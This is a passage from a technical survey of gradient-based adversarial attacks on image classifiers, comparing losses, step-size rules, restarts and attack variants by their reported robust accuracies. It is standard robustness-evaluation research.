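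This count covers only images that PGD missed, and C&W missed some too. In a separate test on another network, only PGD succeeded on 1.84% of images, and only C&W succeeded on 1.57%. Replacing cross-entropy with a margin loss can therefore lose about as many adversarial examples as it gains.

### When the gradient vanishes

Differentiating the cross-entropy with respect to the image gives

$$\nabla \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\nabla z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \nabla z_i = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \, \nabla (z_i - z_y)$$

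The second form follows because the probabilities add up to 1. It is a sum of directions, one towards each wrong class, each weighted by that class's probability. In version 1, class 6 has 29% of the total weight and the other eight wrong classes together have 71%.

If the model is very confident, every wrong class has a probability near zero, and the whole gradient shrinks. In exact arithmetic this would not weaken an ℓ∞ attack, which uses only the gradient's sign. But the 32-bit numbers that most networks use cannot represent a positive value below about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so e⁻¹⁰⁴ rounds to zero. Once the correct class's logit exceeds every other by 104 or more, the gradient is exactly zero and the attack never moves from its starting point.

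A model can reach that point without becoming any more robust. Multiplying all its logits by 260 would raise the lead from 0.402 to 104.5 and make the attack fail. The model would still give the same answer for every image, because the highest logit would remain the highest.

Rounding distorts the gradient well before that. When the combined probability of the wrong classes is below about 3 × 10⁻⁸, as happens when the correct class's logit exceeds a single rival's by about 17, the computed p_y rounds to exactly 1. The factor p_y − 1 becomes zero, and the part of the gradient that lowers the correct class's logit disappears.

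Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues. They ran 100 steps of PGD on cross-entropy after dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack achieved little. Dividing the logits made the attack far more effective without changing the model's decisions.

They also attacked published defences with two versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), one using cross-entropy and the other a targeted form of the DLR loss:

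| CIFAR-10 model | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% |
| Pang and colleagues, with adversarial training | 80.89% | 57.07% | 43.50% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% |

An evaluator who used only cross-entropy would have ranked the first Pang model as the most robust of the four, although it has no robustness at this budget. The choice of loss hardly matters for the Mądry model. Croce and Hein report the rescaling test only for the Atzmon model, so logit scale may not be why cross-entropy fails on the two Pang models.

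### The margin and DLR losses

The gradient of the margin loss is ∇(z_i − z_y), where i is the runner-up class and y is the true class. It has no softmax probability as a factor, so it does not vanish when the model is confident. Multiplying the logits by 260 multiplies the gradient by 260 but does not change its sign. PGD with the margin loss reduced the Atzmon model's accuracy to 40.21% without any rescaling.

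The value of the margin loss still depends on the scale of the logits, and Croce and Hein note that an extreme scale could in principle hide the gradient here too. Their DLR loss removes this dependence by dividing the margin by another gap between logits:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. DLR is −0.402 / (1.438 − 0.314) ≈ −0.36 for version 1 and 0.503 / (3.367 + 0.371) ≈ 0.13 for version 2. Adding a constant to every logit changes none of the three losses. Multiplying every logit by a positive constant changes cross-entropy and the margin but not DLR. Like the margin, DLR is positive only when the model is wrong.

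A drawback of the division is that the attack can now raise the loss without reducing the lead. Suppose that in version 1 the logits of classes 4 and 6 stayed the same but the third-highest logit fell to −1. The lead would still be 0.402, but the DLR loss would rise from −0.36 to −0.16.

Croce and Hein ran APGD with each loss on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness. The average robust accuracy was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR. For models trained for ℓ2 robustness, the differences were small.

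These averages depend heavily on a few models. Three of the 43 account for about three quarters of the gap between cross-entropy and the margin loss: the Atzmon model, the Pang model without adversarial training, and a digit classifier by Taghanaki and colleagues. Of the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at a budget of 8/255, at least eight, including the Mądry model, had lower accuracy under cross-entropy than under the margin loss.

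DLR's advantage over the margin loss is even more concentrated. Two models by Wang and Zhang and one by Zhang and Xu had accuracies 14 to 27 points lower under DLR. Without those three, the margin loss would have been stronger on average by about 0.4 points. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared the same losses using 100 steps of PGD on 30 models, and the margin loss gave a lower accuracy than DLR on every one. DLR is better understood as protection against rare, severe failures than as a generally stronger loss. Croce and Hein make a similar case for DLR, noting that the margin loss was up to 21 points worse on individual models and never more than 5 points better.

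Cross-entropy is clearly useful in one case, against defences that add randomness to the model. An image that barely crosses the decision boundary may fool such a model on one run and not on the next. Maximising cross-entropy keeps lowering the probability of the correct class after the first mistake, which makes the mistake more likely to recur. In all nine of Croce and Hein's tests on randomised defences, APGD with cross-entropy gave a lower accuracy than APGD with DLR (7.19% against 12.63% in one test).

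### Cross-entropy with rescaled logits

Yu and colleagues keep cross-entropy but first divide the logits by the gap between the two highest:

$$\mathrm{CE}\left(\frac{t\, z}{z_{(1)} - z_{(2)}},\, y\right)$$

The attack treats the divisor as a constant when it computes the gradient. An earlier loss called MIFPE sets t to 1, so the highest logit always leads by exactly 1. The 2025 version, T-MIFPE, recalculates t at each step to minimise an upper bound on the relative rounding error in the most important part of the gradient.

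On the Atzmon model, 100 steps of PGD left an accuracy of 79.12% with cross-entropy, 45.10% with DLR, 40.07% with the margin loss and 40.12% with T-MIFPE. On the other 14 CIFAR-10 models in the ℓ∞ tests, T-MIFPE left lower accuracy than all three other losses. It also came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's fixed set of four attacks, on 14 of the 15 models, using 100 steps where AutoAttack needs at least 4,900. On the exception, T-MIFPE left 47.05% and AutoAttack left 39.76%. Most of the benefit comes from the division itself, since choosing t by the theory lowered accuracy by at most 0.19 points compared with setting t to 1.

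Yu and colleagues attribute the improvement to smaller rounding errors. This explanation is convincing for the Atzmon model but less so for models with modest logits, where T-MIFPE still beats plain cross-entropy by two or three points. Rescaling also changes the weights in the gradient. Dividing version 1's logits by 0.402 raises class 6's share of the weight from 29% to 63%, because softmax exaggerates the larger gaps between logits. The rescaled loss then behaves more like the margin loss while keeping some weight on the other classes, which could explain part of the gain.

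### Attacking one wrong class at a time

The margin loss follows whichever wrong class is the runner-up at the moment, and that may be a class that can never win. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, illustrate this with a three-class linear model and an input of a single number. To put figures on it, suppose the correct class is 0, the attacker can change the input by any δ between −1 and 1, and

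$$z_1 - z_0 = -1 + 0.8\,\delta, \qquad z_2 - z_0 = -1 - 1.2\,\delta$$

The margin loss is the larger of these two. When δ is positive, class 1 is the runner-up, and gradient ascent goes to δ = 1, where the margin is −0.2 and the attack fails. When δ is negative, class 2 is the runner-up, and the attack reaches δ = −1, where the margin is 0.2 and the model is wrong. A random starting point has a 50% chance of being negative, so at least one of two attempts succeeds 75% of the time.

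Gowal and colleagues' MultiTargeted attack maximises z₁ − z₀ in one run and z₂ − z₀ in a second. Each difference is a straight line with no false peak, so the second run succeeds from any starting point. The evaluator counts the attack as a success if either run makes the model choose any wrong class.

The same argument holds for a linear classifier with any number of classes and inputs. Cross-entropy and the margin loss are then convex functions of the image, which can have several local maxima at different edges of the allowed set. A difference between two logits is linear, so every local maximum is also global. Gowal and colleagues prove that with C classes and a convex allowed set, C − 1 targeted runs always find the best attack.

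They also ran a million simulations of random three-class linear classifiers. With two restarts, ordinary PGD found an adversarial example in 96.16% of the cases where one existed. When an attack could succeed for only one of the two wrong classes, the rate dropped to 92.39%. Such cases are probably more common with robust classifiers, since few wrong classes are within reach.

Deep networks are not linear, and Gowal and colleagues construct allowed sets for which ordinary PGD is more likely to succeed. But adversarial training tends to make a network nearly linear around each image, and MultiTargeted does well on such networks. With the same number of gradient computations, it lowered the accuracy of the Mądry model on CIFAR-10 to 44.05%, compared with 44.51% for ordinary PGD. On a model trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, the figures were 53.07% and 53.70%. Gowal and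 colleagues tuned ordinary PGD separately for each model but used fixed settings for MultiTargeted, so the comparison if anything favours PGD.

The differences are small but can change a ranking. Xie and colleagues built two ImageNet networks that were identical except that one had extra layers to remove noise from its internal features. The network with the extra layers looked more robust under ordinary PGD, but the two were about equal under MultiTargeted.

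On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model, ordinary PGD did slightly better, reducing accuracy to 88.21% rather than 88.43%. Gowal and colleagues found that this model is much less linear around each image. For such models, it may be more useful to run a single loss from more starting points.

A targeted version of DLR needs a different denominator. If the target t is the third-highest class and the model is still correct, replacing the runner-up's logit with z_t in the original formula gives (z₍₃₎ − z₍₁₎)/(z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎), which is always −1 and has no gradient. Croce and Hein therefore use the average of the third- and fourth-highest logits:

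$$\mathrm{DLR}_t = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)})}$$

The targeted attack is run once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image. This covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10 and avoids running the attack for all 999 on ImageNet. On 35 of 36 models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar set of photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet, the targeted attack lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 12.5 points more than the untargeted one. The exception was the model by Xiao and colleagues, which has uninformative gradients. On MNIST, the targeted attack did worse than the untargeted one on six of nine models.

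This comparison is less even than the one by Gowal and colleagues, because the targeted attack made nine runs per image and the untargeted attack made five. But four extra runs are unlikely to explain gains of several points. Gowal and colleagues found that ordinary PGD stopped improving as they added restarts, and that one run per target beat hundreds of untargeted runs on their CIFAR-10 models.

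### When one logit dominates the gradient

The largest gains from targeting came on models trained by a few particular methods, and Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, offer an explanation. The gradient of the margin loss has two parts, one that raises the runner-up's logit and one that lowers the correct class's logit:

$$\nabla (z_{\max} - z_y) = \nabla z_{\max} + \nabla (-z_y)$$

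Suppose that increasing a pixel lowers the correct logit quickly and the runner-up's logit more slowly. An attack that follows the combined gradient will increase the pixel. If the correct logit soon stops falling, the attack ends up on a plateau where the model still classifies the input correctly. Decreasing the pixel might have raised the runner-up's logit enough to overtake the correct one, even though the correct logit would also have risen at first. Ma and colleagues call this an imbalanced gradient.

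Their measure of it, the gradient imbalance ratio, uses only the pixels where the two parts have opposite signs. They split these pixels into two groups, according to whether the runner-up's part or the correct class's part is larger in magnitude. They then add up the absolute values of the combined gradient in each group and divide the larger total by the smaller. For example, suppose the runner-up's parts at two pixels are 1 and 2, and the correct class's parts are −4 and −1. The combined entries are −3 and 1, so the ratio is 3.

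To see whether the imbalance weakens attacks, Ma and colleagues ran 20 steps of PGD on each part of the margin loss separately. Against a model with standard adversarial training, which had a low ratio, the full margin loss worked better than either part alone. Against four models with high ratios, raising the runner-up's logit alone fooled more images than the full margin loss. All the attacks used the same step size, so the difference comes from the loss.

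Their margin decomposition attack applies this result. It uses one of the loss's two parts for the first 20 of its 100 steps and the full margin for the other 80. Each restart switches to the other part. The table compares the attack with PGD on cross-entropy and with APGD on the targeted DLR loss.

| Training method (CIFAR-10) | PGD | Margin decomposition | Targeted DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 45.32% | 44.70% | 44.52% |
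| Adversarial interpolation | 73.05% | 45.07% | 37.53% |
| Feature scattering | 69.35% | 42.16% | 37.29% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 61.20% | 39.39% | 38.55% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.61% | 39.91% | 35.94% |

PGD gives the wrong order here. Standard adversarial training comes last by at least 15 points under PGD, but first or within half a point of first under both of the other attacks. Replacing cross-entropy with the plain margin loss did not help, since accuracies on the last four models stayed within 0.3 points of PGD's.

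These drops are partly due to step size, not just the loss. Margin decomposition starts with steps of 16/255, while the PGD baseline takes steps of 0.8/255 throughout. In Croce and Hein's results for the adversarial interpolation model, increasing the step size of PGD with the margin loss from 0.8/255 to 16/255 lowered the accuracy from 67.00% to 57.87%. Larger steps probably help the attack get past the plateaus.

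Ma and colleagues trace much of the imbalance to label smoothing, which gives the wrong classes a small, equal share of the target probability during training. This trains the network to keep the wrong classes' logits level, so their gradients become small and the correct class's gradient dominates. Adding label smoothing to standard adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD from 45.32% to 51.15%. Accuracy under margin decomposition went from 44.70% to 44.54%, so the apparent gain of almost six points was due to a weakness of the PGD attack.

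A high imbalance ratio is a warning sign but does not measure robustness. A model trained with MART had a higher ratio than one trained with sensible adversarial training but was 11 points more robust under margin decomposition. The ratio describes the gradient at the original image and can change within a few steps.

Margin decomposition also adds little once an attack uses DLR and targets each class. Its multi-targeted version beat targeted DLR on 12 of 17 models, but by more than 0.1 points on only four. The largest difference was 1.52 points.

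### Changing the loss during the attack

If each loss fails on different images, an attack can use several in one run. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) compares PGD using a single loss (cross-entropy, margin or DLR) with versions that switch between losses. The margin loss was the most reliable single loss on average, although cross-entropy beat it on some models. Combining cross-entropy with the margin loss lowered robust accuracy by a further 1.05 points on average, and combining cross-entropy with DLR lowered it by 1.39.

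Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM), an attack by Liu and colleagues, changes its loss in a fixed order. It aims to maximise the probability of the most likely wrong class minus that of the correct class. Liu and colleagues argue that optimising this difference directly tends to get stuck in local optima, so they divide the attack into stages. A 100-step attack runs two cycles of five stages, with ten steps in each stage.

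Stage 1 lowers the probability of the correct class, p_y. The gradient of −p_y is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p_y, so for an ℓ∞ attack that uses only signs, this stage takes exactly the steps that PGD on cross-entropy would take. Stages 2 to 5 maximise a ratio called DPDR (directional probability difference ratio). While the model is still correct, the ratio for stage n reduces to

$$L^{(n)} = \frac{p_\tau - p_y}{p_\tau - p_{(n)} + 10^{-10}}$$

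where p_τ is the probability of the most likely wrong class and p₍ₙ₎ is the nth-highest probability overall. In version 1 these are 20.24% for class 6, 30.25% for the correct class and 9.83% for the third-ranked class, so the stage 3 loss is −10.01/10.41, or −0.96. The attack can raise it by narrowing the gap between classes 4 and 6 or by pushing down the third class, which frees probability for the others. Stages 4 and 5 do the same with the fourth and fifth classes. In stage 2, p₍₂₎ is p_τ itself, so the denominator is constant and the attack simply maximises the difference in probability. Once the model is wrong, a change of sign in the full formula ensures that the attack keeps pushing the nth class down.

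The next table gives the share of CIFAR-10 test images that a ResNet-34 misclassified under each attack, so a higher figure means a stronger attack. MART, HAT and LOAT are variants of adversarial training.

| Training method | PGD | C&W | APGD | SDM | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 56.55% | 56.28% | 57.28% | 58.79% | 58.70% |
| MART | 48.47% | 53.70% | 49.37% | 54.43% | 55.10% |
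| HAT | 46.91% | 50.63% | 47.66% | 52.92% | 53.24% |
| LOAT | 45.10% | 49.28% | 45.96% | 51.04% | 51.39% |

SDM beats APGD by 4.23 points on average. But C&W also beats APGD on three of the four models, by 3 to 4 points, which suggests that the APGD baseline used a weak loss. Liu and colleagues do not specify which loss they used. *Sequential Difference Maximization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of their work, reports APGD with cross-entropy and with DLR separately. For a MART model, the error rate under APGD was higher than under PGD by 0.90 points with cross-entropy and by 4.45 points with DLR. The difference for MART in the 2026 table is also 0.90 points, so the newer baseline probably used cross-entropy.

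In the 2025 tests, which covered CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets, SDM's average success rate was 2.80 percentage points higher than that of APGD with cross-entropy, but only 1.57 points higher than that of APGD with untargeted DLR. Targeted DLR would be a fairer comparison, but Liu and colleagues test it only as a component of AutoAttack.

SDM has a slightly lower success rate than AutoAttack. An appendix to the 2026 paper reports an average gap of 0.25 percentage points across eight models for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with SDM using 15% to 20% as much computation. SDM was ahead on the two models with standard adversarial training and behind on the other six by 0.3 to 0.7 points. On a large ImageNet model, AutoAttack fooled 70.52% of images in 112 hours, and SDM fooled 70.31% in about three hours. SDM's speed is a stronger argument for using it than its lead over APGD. Replacing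 the APGD part of AutoAttack with SDM raised the average success rate by 0.41 points, so the two methods find partly different adversarial examples.

SDM's advantage also depends on the budget. In Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, APGD fooled more images than SDM at budgets of 16/255 and above, although they write that SDM was the strongest attack at every budget they tried. At 16/255, the success rates were 92.93% for APGD and 92.63% for SDM. Almost every image has an adversarial example within budgets this large, so a better loss can do little to raise the success rate.

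Because SDM works with probabilities, it should fail as cross-entropy does when the logits are very large. If p_y rounds to 1 and the other probabilities round to 0, the gradients of all five stages are zero. Liu and colleagues did not test SDM on the Atzmon or Pang models, where this weakness would be most likely to appear. An evaluator could check for it by dividing the logits by a constant and rerunning the attack.

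Liu and colleagues chose the number of stages and steps by experiment. The choice matters most in short attacks. With ten steps in total, five stages of two steps fooled 1.8 to 5.2 percentage points more images than two stages of five. With 50 steps, the four arrangements they tried differed by at most 0.1 percentage points on every model.

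## How should step sizes and starting points be chosen?

With the loss fixed, the result of a PGD attack still depends on where it starts and how far it moves at each step.

### Why a fixed step stalls

Suppose the loss is highest when one pixel has changed by 0.02, and the attack takes sign steps of 0.04. The change overshoots to 0.04, returns to 0, and alternates between the two for the rest of the run. Halving the step would take it straight to 0.02.

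Plain PGD computes each step from the current image alone, so once it returns to an earlier image, it keeps repeating the same steps. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) found that ℓ∞ attacks often enter such cycles on the surface of the ball when they fail to find an adversarial example. The paper's version of PGD stops at the first repeated image and gives exactly the same robust accuracy with up to 96% fewer iterations, so most of the iterations in a long fixed-step run can be wasted.

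A step can also be too small. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) examined why ten steps of PGD had harmed classifiers for cybersecurity data less than one step of FGSM. PGD grew stronger as the step size rose from 0.005 to 0.10, and overtook FGSM at about 0.05. Ten steps of 0.005 can change a value by at most 0.05, while FGSM uses the whole budget, ε, in one step. The paper recommends a step size of ε divided by the number of steps. With that rule, a value that starts at the centre of the ball can reach the edge only if every step goes in the same direction, which leaves no room for corrections.

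The best step size varies between models. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) tested an MNIST network trained with logit squeezing, a defence that regularises the logits. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, an attack using 40 steps of 0.01 reduced the network's accuracy to 70.6%, and one using 200 steps of about 0.2 reduced it to 39.0%. The same change lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained network only from 95.2% to 92.7%.

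### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD (APGD) so that the evaluator chooses only the number of iterations, N. For an ℓ∞ budget, the procedure is:

```
input: loss L, budget ε, starting point x[0], iterations N

η ← 2ε
x[1] ← project( x[0] + η · sign(gradient at x[0]) )
best ← x[0] or x[1], whichever has the higher loss

for k = 1 to N − 1:
    z      ← project( x[k] + η · sign(gradient at x[k]) )
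    x[k+1] ← project( x[k] + 0.75 (z − x[k]) + 0.25 (x[k] − x[k−1]) )
    if x[k+1] has a higher loss than best:  best ← x[k+1]
    if k is a checkpoint and condition 1 or condition 2 holds:
        η ← η / 2
        x[k+1] ← best
```

APGD's first step size, 2ε, is the full width of the ℓ∞ ball. A sign step of that length from any point inside the ball, followed by clipping, ends at the corner that the Frank-Wolfe method moves toward. APGD can therefore cross the whole ball in a few iterations early in the run.

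The line that computes x[k+1] adds momentum, which damps the large early swings. The attack goes 75% of the way to z and adds 25% of its previous move. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the first step has raised a pixel from 0 to 0.1, where the gradient changes sign. Plain PGD with a step of 0.2 would move the pixel to −0.1. APGD moves it by 0.75 × (−0.2) + 0.25 × 0.1 = −0.125, to −0.025.

APGD reconsiders the step size only at checkpoints. As fractions of N, these are p₁ = 0.22 and then

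$$p_{j+1} = p_j + \max(p_j - p_{j-1} - 0.03,\; 0.06)$$

Each interval is 0.03 shorter than the one before until it reaches the minimum of 0.06. The attack halves the step at a checkpoint if either of these conditions holds:

- **Condition 1:** fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- **Condition 2:** the step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then.

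A cycle of length two raises the loss in at most half its steps, so condition 1 detects it. A longer cycle could raise the loss in four steps and lose all the gains in the fifth. Condition 1 would not detect this cycle, but condition 2 would, because the best loss never improves.

For 100 iterations, the schedule works out as follows:

| Checkpoint | Iterations since the last | Increases needed to avoid condition 1 | Step size if halved every time |
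|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 22 | 17 | ε |
| 41 | 19 | 15 | ε/2 |
| 57 | 16 | 12 | ε/4 |
| 70 | 13 | 10 | ε/8 |
| 80 | 10 | 8 | ε/16 |
| 87 | 7 | 6 | ε/32 |
| 93 | 6 | 5 | ε/64 |
| 99 | 6 | 5 | ε/128 |

The halving at iteration 99 has no effect because the run ends there, so the smallest step the attack can use is ε/64. APGD also returns to the best point found so far whenever it halves the step, because a shorter step searches a smaller area, which should surround that point.

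With 1,000 iterations, the first checkpoint comes at 220, so the attack explores for longer before it narrows its search. Its loss rises more slowly than in a short run but ends higher. An evaluator cannot tell from the schedule whether N iterations are enough, and Liang and colleagues found that a fixed iteration limit can stop APGD too early. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes the method with the same first step and halving rule.

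### How much the adaptive step gains

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness. The six versions used three fixed step sizes (ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε), each with and without momentum, and every attack had 100 iterations and five restarts. APGD lowered robust accuracy more than the best of the six on 32 models with cross-entropy, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with DLR. This is a demanding test for APGD, because the best fixed step differs from model to model and an evaluator would have to try all six versions to find it.

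Momentum with a step of ε/4 was most often the best fixed-step version. APGD improved on it modestly, lowering average robust accuracy by a further 0.84 points with cross-entropy, 0.96 with the margin loss and 1.94 with DLR.

Most of the cases where APGD lost are models on which the extreme step of 2ε worked best. The table shows results with cross-entropy and, for the fixed steps, no momentum:

| CIFAR-10 model | ε/10 | ε/4 | 2ε | APGD |
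|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.93% | 44.83% | 46.46% | 44.56% |
| Feature scattering | 67.38% | 66.79% | 57.31% | 62.03% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 71.69% | 71.42% | 62.52% | 69.36% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 59.16% | 58.24% | 51.29% | 54.80% |

The last three are among the models with imbalanced gradients, where following the gradient leads to a plateau. With a step of 2ε and no momentum, PGD jumps from corner to corner of the ball, which Croce and Hein describe as an informed random search. APGD shortens its step when it stops making progress, which is the wrong response on a plateau. But switching to the targeted DLR loss helps more against these models than any choice of step size.

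Doldo and colleagues dispute that APGD is generally stronger than fixed-step PGD, reporting that it often does no better and sometimes does worse. On ImageNet, they find that fixed-step PGD typically comes within 1% of the robust accuracy found by AutoAttack, which takes much more compute. These results are largely compatible with Croce and Hein's averages. On an ordinary adversarially trained model, PGD with a well-chosen fixed step comes within a few tenths of a point of APGD, whose main benefit is that it doesn't require tuning the step size.

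### Random restarts and the concentration of losses

Many evaluators run PGD from several random points in the ball and count the attack as a success if any run fools the model. To see what these restarts can achieve, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five MNIST and five CIFAR-10 images. For each image, the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. The final points were about as far apart as two random points in the ball would be. The loss dipped along the line between any two of them, so they were distinct local maxima with similar losses.

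Mądry and colleagues conjectured from this that no attack that uses only gradients of the loss would find much better maxima than PGD does. If so, a model that withstands PGD would withstand all such attacks.

The experiment shows that PGD gives repeatable results on these models, so a few restarts are nearly as informative as 100,000. The clustered values may still be far below the global maximum, because, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge, isolated and much higher maxima could exist. If one random start in a million led to such a maximum, 100,000 restarts would have less than a 10% chance of finding it. Even a small difference in loss can matter for an image close to the decision boundary.

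On Mądry and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 model, MultiTargeted beat a PGD attack with 180 restarts of 1,000 steps each by half a point, which shows that even many restarts can miss adversarial examples. But the gap is small, so the conjecture is only slightly off, at least on this model.

On other models the clustering disappears. Mosbach and colleagues ran PGD 10,000 times on single images with an MNIST network trained by clean logit pairing, a method related to logit squeezing. For some images, only a small share of the runs reached a high loss. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 MNIST images under 200 large steps:

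| Training method | 1 start | 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | 92.7% | 88.0% |

Even the adversarially trained network lost almost five points of accuracy, so concentrated losses on a handful of images are a poor reason to skip restarts. The spread of final losses is still a useful diagnostic. More restarts are likely to lower the accuracy further if the spread is wide, but a narrow spread means only that this attack won't lower it much more.

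### Starting from different outputs

Random noise is a weak way to vary the starting point, because the effects of thousands of random pixel changes mostly cancel out. In the earlier CIFAR-10 example, the best ℓ∞ step had an estimated gain of 0.92. If all the gradient entries were equally large, uniform random noise within the same budget would typically change the loss by only about 0.01. The network gives nearly the same logits for all the random starts, even though they are far apart in pixel values.

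Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, proposed varying the logits instead. For each restart, their output-diversified initialisation (ODI) draws a random weight between −1 and 1 for every class. It then takes a few sign steps that raise the weighted sum of the logits:

$$x' \leftarrow \operatorname{project}\big(x' + \eta \, \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_{x'} \, w \cdot f(x'))\big)$$

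With three classes and weights of (0.9, −0.7, 0.1), these steps mainly raise the first logit and lower the second. Two steps are enough, and the ordinary attack then starts from the resulting image. On a robust CIFAR-10 model, the average distance between the outputs at different starting points was 6.41 with ODI and 0.38 with random noise. Two steps of PGD on the usual loss gave 0.43, so the variety comes from the random weights rather than the extra steps.

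Tashiro and colleagues compared the two kinds of start with 20 restarts each. ODI takes two steps, so they shortened the attack that followed it by two to keep the total equal. ODI lowered accuracy from 46.06% to 44.45% on a CIFAR-10 model by Mądry and colleagues and from 43.5% to 42.3% on an ImageNet model. On MNIST, it lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points.

ODI's more striking advantage is that it needs less computation. On the CIFAR-10 model, ODI with 20 restarts of 20 steps did slightly better than the tuned PGD attack with 180 restarts of 1,000 steps. A longer ODI attack, with 3,000 steps per image in total, reached 44.00%, compared with 44.03% for MultiTargeted at 180,000 steps. MultiTargeted also spreads its restarts over different outputs, by aiming at one wrong class at a time, so the similar results are not surprising. With 1,000 classes, using random weights may take less computation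 than a run for every class.

### Conjugate gradients

An attack can also gain variety within a single run. Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*, kept APGD's step-size rule but replaced its gradient and momentum with a conjugate direction. The conjugate gradient method is a classical technique for solving linear equations that combines each new gradient with the previous search direction. Their Auto Conjugate Gradient attack (ACG) computes

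$$s_k = g_k + \beta_k s_{k-1}, \qquad \beta_k = \frac{g_k \cdot (g_k - g_{k-1})}{s_{k-1} \cdot (g_{k-1} - g_k)}$$

and then takes a projected step along the sign of s. Here g is the gradient and s the search direction. Suppose the last gradient and direction were both (3, −4), and the new gradient is (−1, −5). Then β is 9/8 and the new direction is about (2.4, −9.5). A plain sign step would lower the first pixel, but ACG continues to raise it. Unlike APGD's momentum, which has a fixed weight, β depends on how much the gradient has just changed.

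Yamamura and colleagues attacked 64 robust models with the margin loss. With five restarts each, ACG found adversarial examples for more images than APGD on 63 of them. The gain was 0.14 to 1.18 percentage points on 62 models and 6.10 points on the remaining one, a CIFAR-10 model by Ding and colleagues. A single ACG run did at least as well as five APGD runs on about three quarters of the models. The two attacks took almost the same time per iteration.

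The reason seems to be that ACG switches the class it targets. On CIFAR-10, the runner-up class, which the margin loss targets, changed at least once for 42.47% of images under ACG but only 1.36% under APGD. Among the images that only ACG fooled, its final target class differed from APGD's in 96% of cases.

Targeted attacks deliberately try different classes, so they should achieve much of the same gain. On the Ding model, ACG reduced robust accuracy to 44.23%, while Croce and Hein reduced it to 41.74% using APGD with the targeted DLR loss. Their attack used nine runs per image compared with ACG's five, but the result suggests that ACG's largest gain reflects a weakness of untargeted APGD.

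The conjugate direction matters mainly at the start of the attack. On the Ding model, Yamamura and colleagues used it until the step size was first halved, then switched to APGD's direction. The success rate was 55.77%, the same as for the full attack. The reverse order gave 50.85%, close to APGD's 49.67%.

*Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Yamamura, Oe et al., 2024) corrects a flaw in ACG, whose new search direction is almost a copy of the old one when β is very large. The corrected version, ReACG, recomputes β from gradients scaled to unit length and moves the checkpoints for a 100-step run to 43, 62, 70, 78, 86 and 94. ReACG did better than both APGD and ACG on more than 90% of 30 models, by roughly 0.4 to 0.9 points over APGD and 0.1 to 0.4 over ACG. Changing the checkpoints alone moved robust accuracy by at most about 0.2 points on the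 five models used for tuning, so APGD's original schedule was already close to adequate.

### Leaving the ball during the search

PGD computes its gradient without accounting for the perturbation limit, then projects the updated input back into the allowed ball, which can undo much of the step. Two attacks loosen this limit by letting the search leave the ball temporarily.

Lin, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Gradient Descent*, replace projection with a penalty. They study targeted attacks, and they begin with the loss. The targeted margin loss lowers only the strongest rival of the target class. In one failed attack aimed at class 7, classes 8 and 9 took turns in first place, because pushing one down let the other rise. Their minimal difference (MD) loss, which the attack minimises, adds up the leads of all the rivals that are ahead:

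$$\mathrm{MD} = \sum_i \max(z_i + 10^{-15} - z_t,\; 0)$$

If the target's logit is 1.0 and two rivals have logits of 1.3 and 1.2, the MD loss is about 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, and its gradient lowers both rivals' logits at once. Auto-PGD found on average 0.5% to 12.3% more adversarial examples, in relative terms, with the MD loss than with earlier losses, depending on the model and dataset. On the CIFAR-10 models, where the weakest attack succeeded on 3,800 to 6,000 of 10,000 images, a 1% relative increase is about half a percentage point. The advantage applies mainly to attacks that need a particular class, since an untargeted attack succeeds as soon as any wrong class has a higher logit than the correct one.

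Constrained Gradient Descent (CGD) combines this loss with a penalty for leaving the allowed set:

$$w \cdot \mathrm{MD} + (1-w) \sum_i o_i^2$$

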